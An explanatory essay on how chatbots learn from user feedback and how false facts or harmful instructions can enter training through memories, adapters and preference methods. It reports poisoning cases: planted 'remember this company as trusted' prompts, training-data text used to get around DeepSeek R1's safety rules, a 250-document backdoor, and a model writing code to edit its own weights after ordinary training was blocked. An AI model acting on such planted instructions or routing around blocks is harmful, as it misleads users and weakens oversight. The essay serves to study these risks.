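# Training AI Models on What Users Tell Them: False Facts, Harmful Instructions and Defences

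## How a user's instruction can become training data

Companies that run AI chatbots keep much of what their users type, and some train later versions of the model on it. A correction or a thumbs-up in an ordinary chat can then change how the model answers, sometimes only for the person who gave it and sometimes for everyone. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations, unless they opt out.

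A user directive is a plain-language statement, correction or instruction about how the model should answer or behave. A training channel is any route by which input from outside the developer changes the model itself. When a directive goes through a training channel, the user is teaching the model, and usually nobody checks whether the user is wrong or lying.

### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

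A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token. Its weights, which number in the billions in large models, determine those probabilities. During training, a program feeds the model some text, measures the probability the model gave each token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the text more probable. Facts end up spread across many weights, so a developer cannot look up a false sentence and delete it, as one could in a database.

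Fine-tuning is more training of this sort, on a smaller and more selective body of text, after the model already works. It can change all the weights, or it can leave them frozen and train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, built a small assistant that stores everything it learns from its user in an adapter, which a program retrains each night. The base model never changes, so deleting the adapter restores the original model.

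Preference tuning makes approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely, instead of training the model to imitate a text. A user who gives a thumbs-up sends an evaluative signal, indicating only that the response was good. A correction such as "No, it closes on Mondays" is a directive signal because it specifies how the response should have been different. Directive signals can also be used for preference tuning. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite its unsatisfactory answer using the user's follow-up message, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. A single complaint could therefore produce a preference pair without a human ranking the two answers.

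### Where a sentence can lodge, and how far it reaches

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "The museum closes on Mondays, remember that." The sentence can end up in three places, only one of which involves training.

A user's correction first becomes part of the current conversation, which the service gives the model each time it replies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) points out that models can often use such a follow-up message to repair an earlier mistake. The model's weights don't change, so a new chat begins without the correction. In *Guardian Angels* (2025), which argues for models that learn continually from one person, the essayist Gwern complains that such fixes "do not feed back into frozen weights".

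The words "remember that" may also prompt the service to write a saved memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes saved memories as separate from the chat history, so a user who deletes the chat may leave the memory in place. In later chats, the service can add the saved text to the model's input along with the new question. Users no longer need to ask explicitly for something to be remembered. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that compiles memories from many past conversations. The model is the same one that everyone else uses, but it seems to the user to have learned because its input includes the saved text.

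The third place is the model's weights, which training adjusts to fit a dataset that includes the conversation. For personal accounts, OpenAI may train on both chats and remembered information while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on, so a single sentence can end up in all three places. OpenAI may still train on an entire conversation if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise stores the whole related conversation when a user rates a reply. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and both companies exclude their private chat modes from training. These policies only describe what the companies may do, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether a particular sentence was ever used in training.

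The scope of a training update can be one session, one user or all users. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a chat service that updates an adapter on each incoming message and discards it when the session ends. This is a form of test-time learning, in which a model's weights change during use. Kongsilp's nightly adapter belongs to one user and persists. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines the widest scope, in which a developer pools many users' ratings and retrains the model they all share. Some commercial products fall between one user and all users. Engram, a company profiled in AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, trains models on the information of a particular customer, which may be an organisation with many staff.

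| Where the sentence lodges | Who may later hear "closed on Mondays" | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The same user, in that chat | Starting a new chat |
| Saved memory | The same user, in later chats | Deleting the entry and its sources |
| Session adapter | The same user, until the session ends | The end of the session |
| One user's adapter | The same user, in every session | Deleting or retraining the adapter |
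| Shared weights | Every user | Further training, or a return to an earlier version |

If the statement is true, wider scope is better. A correction in the shared weights could spare thousands of strangers a wasted trip.

Suppose the museum used to close on Mondays but has since changed its hours. If the old information is stored in a saved memory or a personal adapter, only the person who gave it misses a Monday visit, and that person can correct it. If it is stored in shared weights, the error reaches people who never saw the original remark and don't know where the answer came from. OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories tend to become outdated, and its newer system revises them as time passes, so that a trip planned for July is later recorded as a trip taken in July. That revision requires only the date, which would not reveal that a museum had changed its hours.

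A user has little reason to lie when the training affects only their own assistant. When it affects all users, a lie can benefit someone such as a rival attraction that wants the museum's Monday visitors. Training that affects only one user can still harm others, though. A user could train a session adapter until the model explains how to defeat the museum's alarm, then copy the answer before the adapter disappears.

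Even an honest, accurate statement can teach a model something false if the training example leaves out its context. Suppose a user says "the museum is closed on Mondays" about one particular museum. Without the earlier messages that identify it, the example might teach the model that museums in general are closed on Mondays.

### Who is teaching, and what

Poisoning means deliberately supplying training data to make a model behave as the attacker wants. In mistaken teaching, a user supplies false or harmful data in the same way but in good faith. The two may look identical in the data, and a defence based on detecting bad intentions will miss honest mistakes.

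Users can mislead a model in training without saying anything false. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, simulated customers asked an assistant to carry out tasks and thanked it even though they could not see whether it had done them. A separate model correctly interpreted their reactions as thanks, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures. Interpreting the customers' words better would not have helped, because the customers did not know whether the tasks had been done.

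Other users are sincere but disagree with each other. One user tells the model that the museum's most famous statue is stolen property, another says that the museum bought it lawfully, and both can cite historians. Users also differ in taste. In a sample of 5,000 ChatGPT users, Jin and colleagues found that 59.8% preferred expert-level answers and 24.1% preferred answers a beginner could follow. Separate adapters can serve both groups, but shared weights require some compromise. If the training process treats the minority's feedback as noise, the majority's preference becomes the default for everyone.

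The content of training data matters as much as its source. Training on a false fact changes what the model asserts, while training on a harmful instruction changes what it does. Someone could in principle check the fact, but an instruction such as "Leave the security checks out of any code you write" is neither true nor false, so somebody has to judge it against a standard of acceptable conduct. Some sentences belong to both categories. For example, "This company is a trusted source" is phrased as a fact but works as an instruction to recommend the company.

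### Why nobody checks, and why developers listen anyway

Verification means checking a claim or instruction that a user has taught the system against a source other than that user. Often no other source is available, as when a user mentions an allergy or their manager's name. Other claims are about public facts that are too new for the available sources. A curator may tell the system on Friday that the museum will close on Mondays from next week, while the museum's website still shows the old hours. A check against the web would then reject the true statement and keep the false one.

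Users send too many messages for people to review carefully. Jin and colleagues classified user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and found that 26.5% were renewed attempts at a request with some feedback attached. At one minute each, a million such messages would take one reviewer about 2,080 eight-hour days, and OpenAI says ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. Software can screen that many messages, and Jin and colleagues used it to discard any rewrite that scored below the original on an automatic measure of quality. But this kind of filter can miss false facts, because an answer that gives the wrong closing day can be as fluent and responsive as one that gives the right day.

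The last obstacle is that the feature exists for cases in which the user is right and the model is wrong. A system that accepted only corrections matching the model's existing answers would learn nothing from them.

Developers have also had reasons to think the risk is small. Hillel and colleagues list three: many users' ratings should dilute any one user's, preference tuning was supposed to affect tone and style more than knowledge, and users can rate a response but cannot write it. Their experiments gave evidence against all three. Dilution looks weakest for obscure subjects. Thousands of people may rate answers about Paris, but a small museum's opening hours may come up only once, and the only rating may then come from someone who is lying. One party can also run many false accounts (a Sybil attack) so that its ratings are counted as coming from many users.

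There are still strong reasons to train models on what users say. A frozen model goes out of date from the day its training data ends, and its users know things that its developers do not. A user who relies on a wrong closing day, for example, finds out on arrival. If the model is not trained on users' corrections, most of that knowledge is lost, and Gwern describes an hour spent correcting a frozen model as "an hour down the drain". Jin and colleagues add that feedback grows with use, while expert-labelled data grows only with the labelling budget. In one of their tests, simulated users pointed out errors in a model's mathematical solutions without giving the right answer, and training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8. The simulated users drew on human annotations of real errors, so the gain shows the benefit of accurate feedback.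 Kongsilp argues that learning from users can also protect privacy, because a small model that learns on the user's own device need not send conversations to anyone.

### Prompt injection and poisoned web pages

Prompt injection is a better-known attack that resembles this one, but it does not change the model's weights. The attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or a link, so that the model follows them. Microsoft (2026) found a persistent variety. Over 60 days, its researchers identified 50 prompts from 31 companies, many behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, instructing assistants to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". It alters the assistant's saved memory, and a user who finds the entry can delete it. However, if a provider trains on remembered information, a planted memory could in principle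 affect the weights later.

Poisoned web pages change a model's weights, which affects every user. The attacker publishes text and waits for a developer to collect it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that became training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which opened a way around its safety rules. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The absolute number of bad examples mattered more than their share of the data, which bears on the dilution argument but does not settle it for chatbots. A web attacker writes the whole document without talking to the model. In the setting that Hillel and colleagues study, the attacker chooses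 the question and the rating but the model writes the answer, so the attacker must first get the model to produce the falsehood.

### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

If researchers assume, for example, that fewer than a fifth of a learner's teachers lie, they can prove what the learner will achieve, or what no learner could. But they can't use theory to find out what share of a chatbot's users are lying.

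Controlled experiments can isolate a cause. Feng and colleagues sent the same twelve messages to a model that updated its adapter as it went and to a frozen copy, then compared attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted. The difference is the effect of the updates, including any changes they made to the model's replies along the way. But the researchers built the learning service themselves, around four open models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, so their result cannot show that any company runs such a service or how a far larger model would behave. Kongsilp followed simulated assistants for up to a year, much longer than most such studies, but also designed the simulated users' habits of praise and complaint.

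Observing deployed systems can show that a failure happened outside the laboratory and how many people it affected. The cause is harder to establish, because outsiders seldom see the training data. A model that gives the wrong closing day may have learned it from someone lying, someone honestly mistaken or an old web page, or may have made it up. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety, because successful poisoning can look like an ordinary error.

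Tests of a defence show whether it stopped the attacks tried in the test. Feng and colleagues found that a filter for harmful messages flagged all their attack sequences before the final request, but a detector for unsafe updates missed every successful attack on the model they tested it on. The filter worked because the messages became openly harmful, whereas a sentence about a museum's opening days would contain nothing openly harmful for it to flag.

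## What the learning rules do with a user's sentence

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number computed from the probabilities the model gives to words. A user's sentence can change the weights only after a rule turns it into a loss. Researchers have published several such rules, and the same sentence has different effects under each.

Suppose a museum opened in 1897. A user asks for the year, the model answers correctly, and the user replies, "No, it opened in 1912." The rules below work the same way whether the user is lying or mistaken. The simplest uses only a rating of the answer. Others use a rewritten answer, the shift the user's reply causes in the model's probabilities, a verdict from a judge model, or the text of the message itself. All logarithms below are natural.

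### Ratings

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a rule for training on single answers that someone has marked good or bad. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who described how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. The loss for one rated answer is:

Thumbs-up: λ − λ × σ(β × (r − z₀))

Thumbs-down: λ − λ × σ(β × (z₀ − r))

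r is the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's current probability divided by its probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy made before this round of training. It starts at 0 and reaches about 0.69 when the answer is twice as likely as it was. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model overall. To estimate it, a program pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with 0. Because the rule subtracts z₀, training gains little from a change that also makes unrelated answers more likely.

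The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. The constant β controls how soon σ levels off. The constant λ is the weight of the rating, and a developer can choose different values for approval and disapproval.

Suppose the model writes 1912 and a user clicks thumbs-up. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.5. If training makes that answer 148 times as likely while z₀ stays at 0, r rises to 5 and the loss falls to about 0.38. The calculation covers the whole answer, so a user who gives a thumbs-up to a clear, friendly paragraph also reinforces a wrong year in the middle of it, even if they never noticed the year.

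KTO has some resistance to bad ratings. An example's effect on the weights is proportional to σ × (1 − σ), which is 0.25 at the start and less than 0.01 once β × (r − z₀) passes 5 in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that if an approved answer has become extremely unlikely during training, the approval may be a labelling mistake, and it then has little effect. They add that difficult examples the model needs may also have little effect. However, r measures how much an answer's probability has changed, not how implausible the answer is. True and false years both start at r = 0, where a rating has its greatest effect. KTO resists a false rating only after other examples have made the false answer much less likely, and for a small museum there may be no other examples.

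Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when users contradict each other, a KTO update with equal weights for approval and disapproval raises the probability of the majority's answer relative to the minority's. They compare this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular rule that trains on pairs of answers. If 60% of the pairs favour 1912, 40% favour 1897 and β is 0.1, their condition implies that 1897 stays ahead at DPO's optimum only if the reference model gave it at least 58 times the probability of 1912. A model with strong prior knowledge could therefore keep the correct answer ahead under DPO even when the majority is mistaken. Each KTO update instead moves the model towards whichever answer has more support, including support from false accounts.

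The weights can also magnify a small number of ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend balancing the two kinds of feedback, so that if there are ten disapproved answers for every approved one, each approval counts 10 to 15 times as much as a disapproval. In their tests, a model trained this way with only a tenth of the approved examples still outperformed DPO. But on a service where users mostly complain, the same setting would make one mistaken thumbs-up count as much as a dozen complaints. Hillel and colleagues used KTO with equal weights for the attack on ratings described in a later section.

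### Rewriting the answer

A rating cannot introduce a year that the model has never written, but a correction can. Under the rewriting method of Jin and colleagues, the preferred answer would presumably contain 1912 and the rejected one 1897. The training program adjusts the weights to maximise:

log σ(β × (r_rewrite − r_original))

Each r has the same meaning as in KTO, except that the probabilities also depend on a persona, a short summary of the user's preferences that a language model has drawn from earlier conversations. The difference between the two r values starts at 0 and grows as the rewrite becomes more probable relative to the original. Each update to the weights is multiplied by σ of minus the scaled difference. This factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model comes to favour the rewrite. If other training moves the model back towards the original, the factor grows, up to 1.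 KTO's updates would weaken in that situation, whereas this rule keeps pushing the model towards 1912.

The results suggest that what a model learns while conditioned on one persona also applies to other kinds of user. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following that involves no user histories, training on rewrites raised the model's win rate from 20.9% to 35.2%. Jin and colleagues also found that data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount of data from 10 users, which gives developers a reason to train one shared model on feedback from many users.

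The rewriting step accounts for little of the gain. Without the quality filter, training on rewrites improved results by 2.5 points in a test based on real users' requests and 3.3 points on standard benchmarks. With the filter, which uses a reward model (a model trained to score answers), the gains were 23.4 and 17.7 points. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the conversations, including harmful feedback and feedback that contradicts the user's earlier requests. Scoring can therefore remove much of the bad feedback, but a false statement can still pass the filter if it is fluently written.

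Part of the noise may come from how Jin and colleagues built the dataset. They kept users' messages to ChatGPT but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from a Llama model. A user's complaint may therefore refer to a mistake that the new answer does not contain, in which case the "correction" makes a correct answer worse. Developers who train on logs from an older model could face the same problem.

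Many requests receive no follow-up. For each of these, Jin and colleagues had the model write 64 answers and used the reward model, which was also given the persona, to pick the best and worst as a training pair. A user's remark can therefore influence training on later questions if it was included in the persona.

### Hindsight distillation

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, published in March 2026, removes the rewriting step. Its method, hindsight distillation, trains a model to answer at once as it would have answered after reading the user's next message. The program goes back to the original answer and calculates the probability of every token twice, once with the conversation alone and once with the user's follow-up added. The difference is the token's advantage:

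advantage = log [ p(token | conversation, follow-up) / p(token | conversation) ]

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the same answer. Training reinforces a token with a positive advantage, meaning that the follow-up made it more likely, and suppresses a token with a negative one. In one of the paper's examples, a user demands a yes-or-no answer about whether water is wet, receives a full sentence and complains. The complaint gives the superfluous words negative advantages, while "YES" remains favoured.

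To get the second probability, the program inserts the follow-up into the original prompt under the heading "The following is a future user message", with an instruction to use it as guidance for the answer. The template includes no instruction to consider whether the message is correct.

The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's ordinary next-token probabilities and its probabilities in hindsight, summed over all positions in the answer. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The program holds the hindsight probabilities fixed during each update, so the ordinary probabilities move towards them. If training fully succeeded, the model would behave as though every user had already sent the correction.

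### A false date, worked through

Suppose that before the user's reply the model gives 1897 a probability of 0.80, 1912 a probability of 0.05 and all other years together 0.15. The false correction changes these to 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. The advantage is then log(0.20/0.80), or about −1.39, for 1897; log(0.70/0.05), or about +2.64, for 1912; and log(0.10/0.15), or about −0.41, for the other years together.

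A program can either compare the full sets of probabilities at each position or use only the advantage of the token that the model wrote. The paper proves that the one-token version, which takes less computation, gives the same update on average, and its experiments use that version. In a single conversation, however, the two updates can differ a lot.

The table treats each year it lists as one token and groups the remaining years into a single token. It shows the push on each token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, before it is multiplied by the learning rate. The push on the written token is its advantage times one minus its probability. Every other token is pushed in the opposite direction, in proportion to its own probability.

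| Year the model wrote | Probability of writing it | Push on 1897 | Push on 1912 | Push on other years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1897 | 0.80 | −0.28 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| 1912 | 0.05 | −2.11 | +2.51 | −0.40 |
| Another year | 0.15 | +0.32 | +0.02 | −0.34 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | −0.28 | +0.18 | +0.09 |

In the example the model wrote 1897, so the top row applies. The update makes the true year less likely, but most of the resulting increase in probability goes to years nobody mentioned, because the program used only the fact that the follow-up made 1897 less likely. One false correction can therefore weaken a true belief without strengthening the false one much.

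The expected update, in the bottom row, is more dangerous. It lowers 1897 by the same amount but pushes 1912 up about twice as much as all other years combined. About two-thirds of that push comes from the rare case in which the model writes 1912 itself and receives the large positive advantage. A program that compares the full sets of probabilities applies the expected update after a single conversation, whatever year the model wrote.

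The average assumes that the user's message stays the same whichever year the model writes, but real users react to what they read. Someone who believes 1912 is correct will not object when the model says 1912 and may thank it, which would change the advantages in that conversation. Many conversations with the same mistaken user would therefore not add up exactly to the bottom row.

The size of the effect also depends on how readily the model changes its answer when contradicted. If the false correction had lowered the probability of 1897 only from 0.80 to 0.78, the advantage for 1897 would have been about −0.03 and the update would have been negligible. False corrections therefore have little effect on a model that keeps its well-supported answers. But the model may have no well-supported answer about an obscure museum, and the template's instruction to use the message as guidance encourages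 it to accept the correction.

### Results with honest feedback

The main experiment in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* used about 14,000 real ChatGPT conversations. These contained about 50,000 interactions, each made up of the conversation so far, an answer and the user's next message. The conversations came from WildFeedback, a curated 3% of the WildChat collection that favours conversations in which users express dissatisfaction or ask for changes. The researchers repeated the training of one model, Qwen3-8B, using an equally large random sample of WildChat instead.

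| Benchmark | Before training | After curated chats | After uncurated chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and curation accounts for much of them, but another comparison shows that the users' messages were their source. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT's answers from the same conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Hindsight distillation, which used the users' follow-ups to judge those answers, instead raised the score to 46.1, although the model's maths and coding score fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

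These results show that ordinary users' mistakes did not cause broad damage, but they are weaker evidence about particular false facts. If a few users had taught the model wrong opening years for small museums, probably none of these benchmarks would have detected the errors. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were practically unchanged, but that test covers widely discussed falsehoods.

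The method worked quickly in the personalisation experiments, where a second language model played a user who liked concise, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 interactions in over 95%. Each batch held 16 interactions, so the first 50 amounted to only about three updates. In another run, the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon switched to detailed, professional answers. A larger model learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

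The method should provide this responsiveness when a user's tastes change, but it also helps a user who lies. The update depends only on how the follow-up changes the model's probabilities, so an honest correction and a deliberate lie can produce the same update. Later honest feedback can quickly undo a false lesson, but only if someone notices the error and objects to it.

The 85% figure does not carry over directly to facts. A preference for brevity applies to almost every answer, so 50 interactions all reinforce it, while a museum's opening year comes up only when someone asks about it. The experiment was also designed to test style, and the judge was instructed to ignore factual correctness, so an answer with the wrong year could have won on style.

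The method has a safeguard against irrelevant messages. When a user responded to a draft email by asking for 27 times 4, the advantages were close to zero throughout the email, so the model would have learned almost nothing. A false correction is relevant to the answer before it, so this safeguard does not stop it. The researchers acknowledge that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". They suggest that the hindsight prompt could include principles for interpreting feedback, but did not test this.

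### Does the method maximise the user's reward?

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* also gives a theoretical reason to expect good results from hindsight distillation. It concludes that, under idealised assumptions, the method implicitly maximises the reward of the user in the conversation, meaning how much that user values an outcome. If this were right, the method would at least serve the person teaching it.

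The argument makes two assumptions. The first concerns the user, who chooses a next message with a probability that grows exponentially with the reward from sending it. The other is that the model, on seeing the message, revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, as if working out which answer had prompted the message. The expected advantage of an answer y to a conversation x is then:

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

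The first term is the user's average reward after that answer. Z is a normalisation term that makes the probabilities of the user's possible messages add up to 1.

Z depends on the answer, so the objective can miss improvements in reward. Suppose the user's reward after one particular answer increases by 100, whatever message follows. Then r and log Z both increase by 100, and the expected advantage stays the same. Maximising this objective therefore does not, in general, maximise reward.

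Under the same assumptions, the expected advantage equals the KL divergence between the messages that follow this answer and the messages that users send overall. It is high when an answer makes the user's next message predictable. For example, a model might give two answers equally often. Users respond to one with thanks 90% of the time and to the other with a complaint 90% of the time, so thanks and complaints are equally common overall. Both answers have an expected advantage of about 0.37, even though users are happy with only one of them.

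The Bayesian assumption also conflicts with how the method behaves in practice. In the same example, a complaint is evidence that the model gave the answer that usually causes complaints, so Bayes' rule raises that answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. But in the paper's examples, a complaint lowers the probability of the offending words, because the template includes an instruction to improve the answer. The proposition therefore does not explain the benchmark gains, which do not depend on it.

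Even a sound version of the proposition would not protect against a user who teaches the model something false. It concerns only the reward of the user interacting with the model, and that reward is highest for a user who wants to hear 1912 when the model says 1912. The formula leaves out the interests of other users, who would also receive that answer if they shared the same weights.

### A judge and a hint

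*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a rating with a correction in one system. The system is built around OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and trains the underlying model while people use the assistant. Users do not need to click anything. After each exchange, a judge model reads the assistant's answer and the user's next message, then scores the answer +1, 0 or −1. If the system collects several scores, it uses the majority.

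Under its instructions, the judge assesses whether the answer fulfilled the user's intent. The instructions list thanks and moving on as signs of success, and state that "A change request IS negative feedback". The reply "No, it opened in 1912" should therefore give the correct answer a score of −1. The instructions don't tell the judge to check when the museum opened.

The judge also decides whether the message contains information that could have improved the answer. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Give 1912 as the opening year." This step may remove useful context, because it turns one person's assertion, perhaps a hesitant one, into a plain instruction. The program adds the hint to the original prompt and measures how it changes the token probabilities, much as in hindsight distillation.

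Both signals then enter a single loss:

loss = w₁ × loss from the score + w₂ × loss from the hint

Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1. In personal conversations the score applies to every token of the answer, so a −1 for the wrong year also discourages a correct street address in the same sentence. The hint is more specific. By default its loss covers the model's four most likely tokens at each position, including ones it did not write. If 1912 is among them, the update can raise its probability directly even though the model wrote 1897. This avoids the weakness of the one-token update, whether the teacher is honest or gives false information.

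The system limits extreme changes by capping each log-probability difference at 1 in either direction. With the probabilities from the earlier example, and assuming that the other years still count as one token, the cap shrinks the hint's push on 1897 from −0.28 to about −0.15 and its push on 1912 from +0.18 to about +0.09. The score of −1 adds another −0.20 to the push on 1897. The model still moves toward the false year, but more slowly than it would without the cap.

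In another stabilising step, the program picks whichever of three candidate hints changes the model's most likely tokens least. This could exclude a badly written hint that would make the model behave strangely. But all three hints come from the same user message, so if the message is false, the program may only be choosing the hint that teaches the falsehood with the least disruption.

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users working on school mathematics. A student disliked formatting that looked machine-made, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading and a teacher wanted friendly comments. When all three shared one model, the combined method took an average of 10.3 sessions to satisfy their preferences from the first answer, compared with 14.1 for the score alone and 29.7 for the hint alone. With a separate model for each user, the combined method took 15.0 sessions,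 so sharing made learning faster. Wang and colleagues suspect that the three preferences were related. If so, the transfer that helped these users could also carry one user's mistakes to the others.

In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, the judge received the correct answer before writing its hint and was told not to reveal it. The judge in the personal version has no such answer, since personal conversations seldom come with one. Wang and colleagues warn in their conclusion that misleading corrections or malicious instructions may poison a model that learns from them directly, and they call for stronger filtering of the training data.

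### Training on the user's own words

The preceding rules all use the message to judge or improve the model's answer. Test-time learning can ignore the answer and train on the message itself. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that needs only the text of incoming questions and updates only an adapter.

The rule uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. For each input, the program calculates:

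weight = 0 if perplexity is at most 20.1

weight = 0.10 × perplexity / 20.1 if perplexity is higher

The threshold is e³, or about 20.1. The training loss is the input's weight multiplied by its perplexity, and reducing it is meant to make the input easier to predict. An input with a perplexity of 40 receives a weight of about 0.2, and one with a perplexity of 100 receives about 0.5. Hu and colleagues found that the model learned more from surprising inputs, while training on very predictable ones could make it worse.

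Learning to predict questions can improve a model's answers. Hu and colleagues explain this by arguing that a small weight change that makes a question more likely usually makes its correct answer more likely too. They checked this on 400 batches of question-answer pairs, and it held in 98.75% of them. After training on the questions alone, Llama3-8B's score rose from 0.245 to 0.321 on geography and from 0.127 to 0.237 on medicine. These scores measure overlap in wording with reference answers, so some of the improvement may reflect closer phrasing. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that requires exact answers, the same model improved from 76.1% to 80.7%.

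Test questions rarely assert anything controversial, but chat messages often do. Feng and colleagues used this rule for the session adapter in their chat service and never trained it on the model's replies. If a user falsely wrote "No, it opened in 1912", that sentence would itself be the training target, even if the model had not accepted or repeated it.

Favouring surprising text may give falsehoods more weight, since a well-informed model often assigns them a low probability, but averaging over tokens can keep a sentence with one false detail below the threshold. Suppose the model predicts nine of a sentence's ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and the tenth, a false year, with a probability of 0.001. The sentence's perplexity is only about 3.7, so the rule would skip it. The same falsehood in unusual or clumsy wording could pass the threshold and receive a large weight. In practice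 the threshold may exclude very little. In Feng and colleagues' sessions, which used deliberately escalating harmful requests, it skipped at most 2% of messages on any of the four models.

Training on the sentence also doesn't guarantee that the model will later answer 1912. The rule makes the model better at predicting the user's words in a user's message, and this effect has to spread to the model's own replies. The check by Hu and colleagues covered questions with their correct answers, so it doesn't show how strongly a false assertion would spread.

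### What the rules measure instead of truth

None of these five rules measures whether a statement is true. KTO measures approval relative to the model's drift, and the filter on rewrites measures quality and fit with a persona. Hindsight distillation measures how much a message changes the model's probabilities. The judge in OpenClaw-RL measures how satisfied the user seems, and test-time learning measures how unexpected the wording is.

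Several of these quantities often correlate with truth. Users tend to be dissatisfied with wrong answers, and a knowledgeable model may resist a false correction, so the methods can improve models when most feedback is honest. The correlation is weakest when a user knows something the model does not. Each rule would perform the same calculation on the user's sentence whether or not the museum really opened in 1912.

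### A model that edits its own weights

Under all five rules, a training program calculates the update. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a model can also change its weights itself. The researchers gave an open 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics practice problems, and let it run tests on itself. The software blocked ordinary training methods. Within a single conversation, the model diagnosed a weakness and wrote code to alter the weights.

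The best edit raised the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 unseen problems. It changed one setting by the same amount throughout a large group of layers, and afterwards fewer answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. The improvement may therefore come more from finishing answers than from new mathematical knowledge. Smaller models did badly under similar conditions. A 9-billion-parameter version submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

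The successful sessions had a check that the five rules lack. Before the model could submit an edit, the software tested it on reserved problems with known answers and showed the model the result. In five of the first eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit. Fan and colleagues had the model work from its own graded answers and did not test corrections from users, whether true or false.

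## What theory says about learning from teachers who may be wrong or hostile

None of the five learning rules tests whether a claim is true, so a developer who wants a model to learn true claims needs other evidence. The easiest evidence to get is what other users say. If several people say that the museum closes on Mondays, the claim is more likely to be right than if only one does. Theorists have worked out when this reasoning holds, how many users can lie before it fails, and what resources it requires.

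### Majority votes

Suppose five users say whether the museum closes on Mondays, and the developer trains the model on the majority's answer. If each user is right 90% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 99.1% of the time. But if an old guidebook has misled most visitors, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. More votes then make the result worse, and with 101 such users the majority is right about 2% of the time.

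Users' independence matters as much as their accuracy. If all five users copied their answer from one website that is right 90% of the time, the majority is also right 90% of the time, which is no better than asking one of them.

Liars who work together do more damage than careless users because they all give the same false answer. The table shows the chance that the majority is correct when one party controls some of the five accounts and always votes for the false answer.

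| Accounts the party controls | Other users right 90% of the time | Other users right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 31.7% |
| 1 | 94.8% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

With three accounts, the party decides the answer whatever the other two users know.

### False accounts

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) analysed networks of computers whose owners don't know each other. Such networks often guard against bad participants by giving the same task to several participants, but this fails if one participant pretends to be several. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a participant can always do this except under unrealistic conditions.

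A chat company issues its own accounts, so it can act as that authority by asking for a payment, a phone number or an identity document. If it doesn't check who each person is, several of Douceur's results still apply. If opening an account takes resources, an attacker with 50 times the resources of the poorest user the company wants to admit can open 50 accounts. If the company tests accounts one after another, the attacker can use the same resources to pass every test. Letting established users vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker with enough accounts to vouch for one newcomer can vouch for an unlimited number.

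Fake accounts also reduce the share of liars that a system can withstand. If each liar runs ten accounts, a system that tolerates lies from 20% of accounts can tolerate only about 2% of people lying.

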